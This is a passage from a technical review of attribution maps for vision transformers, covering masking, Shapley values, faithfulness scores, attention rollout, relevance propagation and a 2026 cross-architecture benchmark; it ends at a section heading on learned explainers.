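# Transferring attribution explainers between vision transformers without retraining

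## Attribution maps, vision transformers and how faithfulness is scored

An attribution method explains one prediction of a trained model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For an image classifier, the scores form an attribution map, usually shown as a heat map over the image. Some methods compute each map by running the classifier many times on altered copies of the image. Faster methods use a second neural network, called an explainer, that is trained to output the map in a single pass. Because an explainer learns from one particular classifier, a developer who changes the classifier, or only the dataset it works on, normally has to train a new explainer. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this retraining for vision transformers, now a standard design for image classifiers. Judging these proposals requires knowing how a vision transformer works and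 how researchers check whether a map describes it correctly.

### How a vision transformer classifies an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design already standard for text, to pieces of images instead of words. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels on a side, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. In the common case, a 224-pixel-square image with 16-pixel patches, this makes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each of these patches holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three color channels), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length $D$, called a token. The model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector specific to its place in the grid, because otherwise the network would have no information about where each patch was. It also puts a class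 token at the front, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in ViT-Base). Each layer first applies attention, which computes a weight for every pair of tokens and updates each token with a mix of information from all the tokens, in proportion to those weights. A small network then transforms each token separately. Because attention spans the whole image from the first layer, any token's final vector can contain information from any patch, so inspecting the final tokens isn't enough to determine which patches produced the prediction.

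After the last layer the model keeps only the class token's vector, which serves as the representation of the whole image. A final classifier turns this vector into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Everything up to the vector is the backbone, and the final classifier is the head. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *TVE*, who proposed an explainer meant for reuse across tasks, write the model for task $t$ as

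$$f_t = H_t \circ G,$$

where $G$ is the backbone and $H_t$ the head. The two parts are very unequal in size. ViT-Base has about 86 million weights, nearly all of them in the backbone, while a linear head for ten classes needs only 7,690. Developers usually obtain the backbone by training on a large dataset, and then put a small head on it for the job at hand.

### What an attribution map claims

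Most attribution methods are post-hoc, a term that *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses for methods that explain an already trained model without modifying it. The model being explained is called the target model. Given an image and a class, the method returns a map with one score per pixel or patch, and the map generally differs between classes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example in which a classifier detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

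An attribution map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the target model's prediction depends on, so a faithful map may look wrong to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road to recognize the car, a correct map highlights the road, although a person who had drawn a box around the car would count that as a miss. With a borrowed explainer, the greater danger is an unfaithful map that looks right, since a map that neatly outlines the car looks plausible for almost any car classifier.

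How far the claim is causal depends on what someone changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. But Petsiuk and colleagues call their measures causal. The two positions are compatible if the causal claim covers only changes to the input. Blanking out a patch and rerunning the classifier shows how the classifier responds to the blanked image, but not what would happen if the road or the animal itself changed.

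Sarpong and Commey also argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two maps can therefore disagree because the methods define importance differently, even if neither map is wrong. So a transferred map may differ from another map for reasons unrelated to the transfer.

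### Masking and the reference image

To find out whether a patch matters, one can hide it and run the target model again. A classifier normally expects a complete image, however, so something has to fill the hole. The filler comes from a reference image, commonly a black picture, a uniform one in the mean color of the dataset, or a blurred copy of the original. If $S$ is the set of patches left visible, the basic quantity is

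$$v(S) = f_t(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

the probability of the chosen class when the patches in $S$ keep their content $x_S$ and all the others take theirs from the reference image $x'$.

Suppose an image has four patches, A, B, C and D, and a classifier gives the class "dog" a probability of 0.90. Masking all four patches lowers the probability to 0.05. Masking only A lowers it to 0.40, while masking only D lowers it to 0.85. This suggests that the prediction depends far more on A than on D.

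The choice of filler for hidden pixels affects these scores. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval piece of an image on a plain canvas as a balloon. When they add regions, they therefore start from a blurred canvas, which avoids such sharp edges. When they remove regions, they use a constant value instead, because a good classifier can often compensate for a small blurred area using its surroundings. Wang and colleagues set hidden pixels to zero after normalization, which is roughly the average pixel value. Schinagl and colleagues avoid choosing a single filler by averaging results over black, mean-colored and blurred references.

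A transformer can instead be made to ignore the hidden tokens, so no filler color is needed. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, do this by setting the hidden tokens' attention values to a large negative number before the softmax. The classifier may still behave oddly on partial images if it wasn't trained on any, so they also fine-tune a copy on randomly masked images to match the original's full-image predictions as closely as possible. At its optimum, this copy outputs the average of the original model's predictions over all images that share the visible patches.

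That average is a different quantity from the $v(S)$ above. According to Sarpong and Commey, filling in features independently of the visible ones gives the same result as averaging over what is likely given the visible ones only if the features are independent of each other. Neighboring patches of a photograph are not independent, so two explainers that use different kinds of masking estimate different quantities, even when both outputs are called the importance of a patch.

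### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Masking one patch at a time misses interactions. If two patches each show one of a dog's ears, hiding either may change little because the other remains, and both would then look unimportant. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a profit among players, deals with this by averaging a patch's effect over all orders in which the patches could appear. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give it for $d$ players, here patches, as

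$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

with $D$ the set of all patches. In the four-patch image, let A alone yield a probability of 0.60. Then A adds 0.55 if it appears first on a blank image (from 0.05 to 0.60) and 0.50 if it appears last (from 0.40 to 0.90). Its Shapley value is the mean of such additions over all 24 orders.

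The four values must add up to 0.85, the difference between the full and the blank image. Patches with equivalent contributions get equal values, and a patch that never changes anything gets zero. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that among explanations that express a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three requirements. The contributions must add up to the prediction, absent features must get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every context, that feature's value must not decrease. The values are unique only for a given $v$, so a different reference image gives different values.

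The trouble is the number of subsets. Four patches have 16, and 196 patches have about $10^{59}$. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP replaces the full enumeration by a regression. Write a mask as a list $z$ of ones for visible patches and zeros for hidden ones, and approximate the masked predictions by a linear model,

$$v(z) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i z_i.$$

The method chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared errors over all masks, each error multiplied by the weight

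$$\mu(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible patches. With exactly these weights, the fitted $\beta_i$ equal the Shapley values. For four patches the weight is 1/4 for masks that show one or three patches and 1/8 for those that show two. For the empty and the full mask the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which forces the fit to be exact there: $\beta_0 = 0.05$ in the example, and the other coefficients sum to 0.85. A program can build these two constraints into the algebra or, as in the software package *shapr* (2025), approximate them with a large finite weight such as $10^6$.

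In practice, Kernel SHAP samples masks with probability proportional to $\mu$, runs the target model on each, and solves the regression on that sample under the two constraints. With 196 patches, the sampler is about 49 times as likely to draw a mask that shows one patch as a mask that shows 98, so the sample consists largely of almost empty and almost full images. Covert and Lee showed that the estimate converges on the true values as the sample grows. They could not prove that it is unbiased for a finite sample, but in their experiments on tabular data the bias was negligible and nearly all of the error came from variance. Pairing every mask with its complement reduced the variance further.

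Covert and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP needs more than 100,000 masks to converge for vision transformers, and each mask requires a run of the target model. This amount of computation is the main argument for amortized explainers, which are networks trained to output the map in one forward pass.

### Four scores for faithfulness

Exact Shapley values are out of reach for an image of 196 patches, so researchers mostly test a map by other means: they mask patches in the order of the map's scores and watch the class probability. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests, deletion and insertion. In the formulation of Schinagl and colleagues, $M^{(k)}$ marks the $k$ highest-scored positions of an image $I$, and $I_0$ is the reference image. The two series of test images are

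$$I_{\text{del}}^{(k)} = I \odot (1-M^{(k)}) + I_0 \odot M^{(k)}, \qquad I_{\text{ins}}^{(k)} = I \odot M^{(k)} + I_0 \odot (1-M^{(k)}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Deletion starts from the original and blanks out the top $k$, while insertion starts from the reference image and fills in the top $k$. Each score is the mean class probability over the series:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\bigl(I_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\bigr), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\bigl(I_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\bigr).$$

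A good ranking makes the probability fall early in deletion and rise early in insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

For the earlier four-patch image, one map might rank the patches A, B, C, D and another D, C, B, A. Deleting patches in the first order lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and finally 0.05. Deleting them in the second order lowers it to 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and finally 0.05.

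| Patches deleted or inserted | Deletion, A first | Deletion, D first | Insertion, A first | Insertion, D first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The insertion columns require no new runs of the model if both tests use the same reference image, because inserting only A then produces the same picture as deleting D, C and B. Petsiuk and colleagues use different reference images for the two tests, so their pictures don't match in this way. The two tests also probe different regions of the space of images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion begins from an arbitrary picture far away from it.

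Real scores are less clear-cut than the invented ones. Schinagl and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on a ViT-Base classifier using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the predicted class, deletion scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.29 and insertion scores from 0.50 to 0.65.

Fidelity+ and Fidelity− express the same kind of test as a drop from the original probability. The pair came into image attribution from work on graph neural networks, and the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines it in two versions, one for the change in accuracy and one for the change in predicted probability. Wang and colleagues use the probability version. With $S^*$ the set of top-ranked patches and $\mathcal{D}$ the test images,

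$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \bigl(f_t(x) - f_t(x_{\setminus S^*})\bigr), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \bigl(f_t(x) - f_t(x_{S^*})\bigr).$$

Here $x_{\setminus S^*}$ is the image without its top patches, and $x_{S^*}$ is the image with only those patches. A faithful attribution map should have high Fidelity+ and low Fidelity−. If $S^*$ contains only A, Fidelity+ in the example is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and Fidelity− is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

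Both scores depend on how many patches $S^*$ contains. Wang and colleagues define sparsity as the share of patches selected, compute the scores at sparsities from zero to one, and report the area under the curve, which amounts to an average. *FlowX* (2022), a method for graph networks, defines sparsity as one minus the share selected, so a sparsity of 0.2 means that a fifth of the input is selected in the first paper and four fifths in the second.

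Averaged over the four steps of the example, Fidelity+ for the ranking with A first is 0.71, which equals the original 0.90 minus the unrounded deletion score. Fidelity− is 0.11, which is 0.90 minus the insertion score. If the reference image and steps are the same, the two pairs of scores therefore rank competing maps of one target model identically, and reporting all four scores amounts to only two distinct tests. The subtraction also makes the Fidelity scores depend on the target model's confidence. A classifier that starts at 0.50 cannot lose more than 0.50, however good the map, so raw Fidelity+ values are hard to compare between target models.

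All four scores use only the map's ranking of the patches, so an explainer could get every magnitude wrong and still score perfectly. The results also vary with the reference image and the masking method, a weakness that matters more once an explainer has moved to a new model.

### What can change in the target model

A native explainer is tested on the target model it was trained for. A transferred explainer is tested on a different model or task, and some transfers are much harder than others.

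The smallest change is a new task on the same backbone. A developer replaces the old head with one that has an output for each new class, and trains only that head. In the notation above, this changes $H_t$ but leaves $G$ as it was, so every image, masked or not, still produces the same feature vector.

Fine-tuning on new data also changes the backbone's weights. The architecture stays the same, but $G$ becomes a different function and produces different feature vectors. Dosovitskiy and colleagues usually train a new head and fine-tune the backbone together, so isolating the effect of the new task requires freezing the backbone. Wang and colleagues trained their target models both ways. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, ViT-Base reached 92.2% accuracy with a frozen backbone and 98.9% after full fine-tuning, so the new weights changed many predictions. On photographs of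 cats and dogs, the figures were 99.6% and 99.5%. Two models with nearly equal accuracy may still rely on different patches, and an explainer's success on the frozen model is not evidence that it works on the fine-tuned one.

A change of architecture replaces the network itself. Besides ViT-Base, Wang and colleagues explain Swin-Base, which computes attention inside shifting windows of the image, and DeiT-Base, which keeps ViT-Base's layout almost unchanged and differs mainly in its training. Moving from ViT-Base to DeiT-Base is therefore closer to a change of weights than to a change of architecture. Even models in the same family can have incompatible parts. The feature vector has 768 entries in ViT-Base and 1,024 in ViT-Large, so a head made for one cannot process the output of the other. An explainer that works with feature vectors has the same problem. One that takes only the image as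 input will still return a map, but the new model may not use the patches the map highlights.

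## Attribution methods that need no trained explainer

Many attribution methods compute every map directly from the target model, either by reading its internal signals or by masking the input and observing the output. If a developer retrains the model, the same code works on the new weights, since there is no trained explainer to update. Changing the architecture is harder, because formulas that use internal signals assume particular components, such as a class token.

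### Attention rollout

In the last layer, the class token has one attention weight for every patch token, and plotting these weights on the patch grid gives a heat map without a trained explainer. But earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so a high weight on a token doesn't mean that the patch at that position mattered.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer computes several attention matrices in parallel, and rollout averages them into one matrix $W_\ell$. A layer also adds its input to its output (a residual connection), so each token keeps part of its old content. Rollout represents this by mixing the attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

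$$A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

The class token's row of $R$ is the attribution map.

Take a model with a class token, two patches A and B, and two layers. In the second layer, the class token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to A and 0.6 to B. After mixing with the identity, this row becomes 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying it by the first layer's mixed matrix gives

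$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.05&0.4&0.55\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.385&0.38&0.235\end{pmatrix}.$$

Going by the second layer alone, B appears to matter three times as much as A. But rollout ranks A higher, at 0.38 against 0.235, because the first layer had already mixed much of patch A's content into token B.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. For a small transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, they compared each word's score with the effect of blanking out that word. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. For a pretrained sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They advise caution because rollout simplifies so much. *Interior interpretability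 with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's hidden vectors change.

Rollout uses only attention weights and ignores the head, so it produces the same map for every class. Putting a new head on a frozen backbone leaves the map unchanged, even if the new task depends on different patches. Rollout therefore needs no changes to transfer between tasks, but it cannot show how the relevant patches differ between them.

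### Relevance rules and gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, brought the class into the calculation through relevance propagation. The method puts a relevance of one on the output for the chosen class and passes it backward through the network. If input $a_j$ contributes $z_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$ to output $i$ of a linear layer, the basic rule gives it the relevance

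$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{ik}}\, R_i .$$

If an output has relevance 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.2. Each output's relevance is fully distributed among its inputs, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

Residual connections can make the rule unstable because they add numbers of opposite sign. If contributions of 101 and −100 add up to 1, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 101 and −100. The total is still correct, but the individual scores become very large. In attention, the rule doesn't conserve the total, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevances at both kinds of step and count only positive contributions in the linear layers.

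They then combine the relevance $R_\ell$ that reaches each attention matrix with the gradient $\nabla A_\ell$, which measures how the class score would respond to a small change in each attention weight:

$$\bar A_\ell = I + \operatorname{mean}\bigl(\nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell\bigr)^+, \qquad C = \bar A_L \bar A_{L-1}\cdots \bar A_1 .$$

The mean is over the layer's parallel attention matrices, and the plus sign means that negative values are set to zero. As in rollout, the map is the class token's row of the product. But the gradient and the relevance both pass through the head, so this map changes when the class or the head changes.

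Chefer and colleagues masked ImageNet pixels in order of relevance and measured ViT-Base's accuracy, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 90%. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, accuracy was 17.0% with their method and 20.1% with rollout (lower is better). When the least relevant were removed first, it was 54.2% with their method and 53.1% with rollout (higher is better). Rollout ignores the class, so its small deficit is surprising, and probably reflects the many ImageNet photographs with one main object. Most of the improvement in the first test remained when they used only the last layer and skipped the multiplication, which gave an accuracy of 18.0%.

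The same rules work for any new checkpoint of the same architecture, with one forward and one backward pass per image, but a new type of layer may need a new rule. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extends the approach to models in which two inputs, such as an image and a question, attend to each other. The paper describes the method as one for any transformer, but the three designs it covers use the same attention mechanism and differ in which inputs attend to which.

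LeGrad (Bousselham and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal. According to Schinagl and colleagues, it uses the gradient with respect to the attention scores directly as the attribution, whereas earlier methods used gradients to weight the attention maps. It took about 0.006 seconds per image on ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, so it may be close to zero for patches that can replace each other, such as the dog's two ears. Schinagl and colleagues also warn that gradient methods can favor low-level features such as edges and textures.

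### Masking inputs or tokens

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with the deletion and insertion scores, needs only the target model's output. It generates thousands of random masks $M_1,\dots,M_K$, runs the model on each masked image, and gives position $j$ the score

$$s_j = \frac{1}{K\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_t(x\odot M_k)\, M_{k,j},$$

where $M_{k,j}$ is one if mask $k$ shows the position and zero if it hides it, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of the image that stays visible. A position scores highly if the class probability tends to be high when it is visible. In the earlier four-patch image, showing only A and B gave a probability of 0.80, and showing only C and D gave 0.20. With just these two masks, A and B would both score 0.80, and C and D would both score 0.20. Separating A from B takes more masks, and a grid of 196 patches takes very many.

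ViT-CX and TIS adapt masking to vision transformers. Schinagl and colleagues describe ViT-CX as scoring patch tokens by their causal effect on the output, and TIS as removing subsets of tokens. A standard vision transformer can process a sequence of any length, so TIS needs no filler color for the removed patches. TIS would lose this advantage on a model that requires a complete grid of tokens, whereas RISE runs on any image classifier.

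The developer has nothing to redo for a new model, but every image takes a lot of computation. Schinagl and colleagues timed the methods on ViT-Base, where ViT-CX took 0.86 seconds per image and TIS 1.17 seconds, over a hundred times as long as LeGrad. The extra computation didn't always produce a better map. TIS had a better deletion score than LeGrad (0.142 against 0.167), but ViT-CX had a worse one (0.175). Kernel SHAP, with its 100,000 masks, needs far more computation than any of them.

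### Why the formulas fail on newer designs

Rollout and Chefer et al.'s relevance rules suit transformers in which every token attends to every other and the number of tokens stays fixed. Several newer designs drop at least one of these properties, mostly to save computation.

Swin computes attention within windows, so it never produces the full token-by-token matrix that rollout multiplies. Between stages, it also merges each block of four neighboring tokens into one. This shrinks a 14-by-14 grid of tokens to 7 by 7, so the 196-by-196 matrices before the merge can't be multiplied with the 49-by-49 matrices after it. PVT shortens the list of tokens that the others attend to, which makes its attention matrices rectangular. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which drops the softmax and reorders the multiplication so that the model never computes a weight for each pair of tokens.

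These models also have no class token. They usually average the final tokens before the head, so even a complete rollout matrix would have no obvious row to use as the attribution map. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) could therefore apply rollout to only one of the seven transformers in their benchmark, the plain ViT-Base.

### The August 2026 benchmark

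Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark involves no explainer training. It tests whether a method that works well on one architecture also works well on others. They ran 13 methods on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and on seven transformers: ViT-Base, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. They used each method to explain the predicted class on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

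Six of the methods use gradients with respect to pixels. Saliency takes the gradient's size, Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, and Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one. SmoothGrad and VarGrad compute the mean and the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image, and GradientSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradient, while Grad-CAM++ derives its weights from higher-order derivatives. Rollout and AttnLRP, a later form of relevance propagation, use the attention layers. RISE, Occlusion and LIME mask parts of the image. Occlusion slides a gray patch across it, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the transformer's responses to the masked images.

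The benchmark covers faithfulness, localization, robustness, complexity and compute. For comparison with earlier work, it includes the Pointing Game, a localization test that counts how often the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside the box around the object. Max-Sensitivity measures how much the map changes after a slight change to the image, so lower values mean more stable maps.

| Method | Pointing Game, ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Max-Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | Time per image (ms) |
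|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.69 | 32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 480 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 3.29 | 22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 21 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 16.41 | 40 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 33 |
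| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 17.18 | 24 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | – | 0.09 | 41 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | – | 0.93 | 57 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 11,011 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 670 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1,488 |

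The objects are large and central, so a random pixel scores 0.61. Grad-CAM++ is close to the top on ResNet-50 but falls below 0.61 on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM leads on ResNet-50 and does well on most transformers, but comes last on EfficientViT-B2. Integrated Gradients drops from 0.92 on ResNet-50 to 0.64 on ViT-Base. Across all pairs of backbones, the method rankings have a mean rank correlation of 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is 0.17.

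The failures have different causes. Grad-CAM++ divides by a sum of second and third derivatives, and Nishankar and colleagues argue that these terms can cancel under global attention, leaving a divisor close to zero. In a separate run on 100 images with ViT-Base, Grad-CAM++ had a median sensitivity of 2.0 but a worst value of 523. Plain Grad-CAM averaged 0.27 in that run and 1.94 in the main results, which used a different implementation and read a different layer. The same method can therefore score very differently on one model. On EfficientViT, linear attention spreads features so evenly over the grid that Grad-CAM's peak misses the object.

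Nishankar and colleagues' main measure of localization is a stricter test, the Energy-Based Pointing Game. It measures how much of a map's total score lies within the object's exact outline, and a random map would get 0.18. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B falls from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51, and no method exceeds 0.60 on any backbone. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones. Rollout's maps are very stable but close to uniform, and its Pointing Game score of 0.64 is barely above chance. That score is hard to reconcile with Rollout's good results in Chefer and colleagues' masking test, though the difference may arise because the Pointing Game considers only one pixel.

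The benchmark's complexity score measures how concentrated a map is, which is a weak indicator of quality. LIME's maps were the most concentrated and RISE's the least, but a coarse map can look concentrated just because it consists of large blocks. The timings are also rough, since SmoothGrad appears faster than Saliency even though it averages many gradients and Saliency needs only one. The difference in running time between gradient and masking methods is too large for such errors to explain.

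The benchmark measures faithfulness mainly by faithfulness correlation, which changes random sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the resulting change in the output. All the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues note that scores for single images vary by about 0.23, but averaging over 1,000 images reduces that noise to less than 0.01. Their stronger evidence is a Friedman test, which found no consistent ranking of the methods across the backbones (p = 0.57). A second score, the faithfulness estimate, came closer to separating the methods but missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). For Grad-CAM, this score was positive on ResNet-50 and negative on MaxViT-S.

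The test setting may explain much of the null result, because each test changed only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, which barely affects a good classifier's output. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration. Deletion removes much larger areas, and it distinguished the nine methods that Schinagl and colleagues compared on ViT-Base.

The eight backbones also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million weights, so some differences in the benchmark's results may be due to size rather than architecture. Maps that cover the object score higher on localization, so the benchmark's clearest results are more about how plausible the maps are than how faithful they are.

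### HiLRP: rules for operations instead of architectures

Relevance propagation can fail even when its heat maps look right. AttnLRP has rules for standard attention, but none for token merging or linear attention. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five newer backbones, using plain gradients where a rule was missing. The total relevance at the input should have matched the class score, but it was zero on four of the backbones and 3.08 times the class score on Swin-B. The zeros arise because this kind of software computes an activation's relevance as its value times its gradient. A normalization layer gives the same output if all its inputs double, and for any such function these products add up to zero. The pixel with the highest relevance still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images.

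Nishankar and colleagues observed that most current architectures arrange the same four kinds of operation in different ways. Their method, HiLRP, gives each kind one rule, which avoids deriving separate rules for each architecture.

| Operation | Examples | What the rule does with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, convolutions, token merging | Divides it in proportion to the contributions |
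| Product of two image-dependent quantities | Attention weights times token contents | Holds the attention weights fixed and passes everything to the contents |
| Normalization or gating | Softmax, layer normalization | Treats the divisor as a constant |
| Reordering | Splitting into windows, shifting them | Moves it along with the entries |

The rules aim for conservation at every layer $\ell$:

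$$\sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = \sum_i R_i^{(\ell+1)} = f_c(x),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ before the softmax. For a linear map, this follows from exchanging the order of two sums. With $z_i=\sum_j z_{ij}$,

$$\sum_j\sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_i}R_i = \sum_i R_i\,\frac{\sum_j z_{ij}}{z_i} = \sum_i R_i .$$

If every operation conserves the total, so does any chain of them, apart from small losses where a layer adds a constant or the software guards against division by zero. Token merging needs no rule of its own because it concatenates four tokens and applies a linear map. To cover a new backbone, a developer labels each module as one of the four kinds. The method then needs one forward and one backward pass per image. A built-in check stops the program if a normalization layer runs without its rule.

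Conservation alone doesn't make a map faithful, because a method that assigned the entire class score to one arbitrary pixel would conserve it perfectly. The rule for attention, which holds the attention weights fixed, retained 0.82 of the relevance in an ablation, against 0.29 for AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. However, it assigns no relevance to a patch for influencing the prediction by redirecting attention.

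Conservation is also incomplete in practice. Nishankar and colleagues confirmed it to machine precision for individual operations, but the pixel scores, which should sum to the class score, summed to 0.77 of it on Swin-B, 0.38 on PVT-v2, 0.35 on EfficientViT-B2, 0.16 on MaxViT-S and 0.13 on EfficientViT-B1. They attribute the loss to a modified rule in the first layers, which favors positive weights to reduce noise.

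HiLRP's comparison covers ten architectures, the benchmark's eight plus DeiT-B and the convolutional ConvNeXt-B, but HiLRP was run only on the eight transformers. Its Pointing Game scores were 0.98 on PVT-v2, 0.97 on EfficientViT-B2, 0.96 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B1, 0.90 on DeiT-B, 0.86 on MobileViT-v2 and 0.70 on ViT-Base. Nishankar and colleagues claim the highest average and the smallest spread of any method. HiLRP does have the highest average, but its scores range from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's on the same models range only from 0.80 to 0.90. They also name MobileViT-v2 as HiLRP's weakest backbone, although its score on ViT-Base is lower. Grad-CAM reached 0.93 on the standard ViT-Base, so HiLRP's advantage in localization is limited to newer designs.

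Comparison with Shapley values is a more informative test of faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues estimated Shapley values for segments of 50 images and calculated their rank correlation with each method's scores. HiLRP reached 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM reached 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08 on the same models. With an uncertainty of about 0.06 on each figure, only the difference on EfficientViT is clear. On Swin-T and PVT-v2, both methods agreed better with the Shapley values than Integrated Gradients, which reached 0.19 and 0.28.

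The two papers give different reasons for Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT. *HiLRP* attributes it to a missing spatial feature map at the end of the network, but in the benchmark paper, Nishankar and colleagues report finding a 7-by-7 map there. The flattened features are therefore the better explanation. Many of the baseline scores in the two papers are identical, so *HiLRP* does not independently confirm the benchmark.

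The four rules don't cover every design. MobileViT-v2 normalizes over the whole image, which makes every location depend on all the others, and Nishankar and colleagues found no satisfactory rule for this. State-space models, which pass information along a sequence without attention, would need a fifth rule. How strongly the method favors positive weights is a free setting. It changes the maps on every backbone, and on EfficientViT-B2 it also changes how well the method conserves relevance.

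## Why a learned explainer is tied to one model and one dataset

RISE, Kernel SHAP and the gradient methods compute each image's explanation from scratch, whichever model they explain. Learned, or amortized, explainers do most of their computation once, during training, so only they need retraining for a new target model. Wang and colleagues overstate the problem in their abstract, where they write that existing work cannot transfer explanations across models and tasks. In their introduction, they more accurately limit this criticism to learned explainers.

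### Learning Shapley values without computing them first

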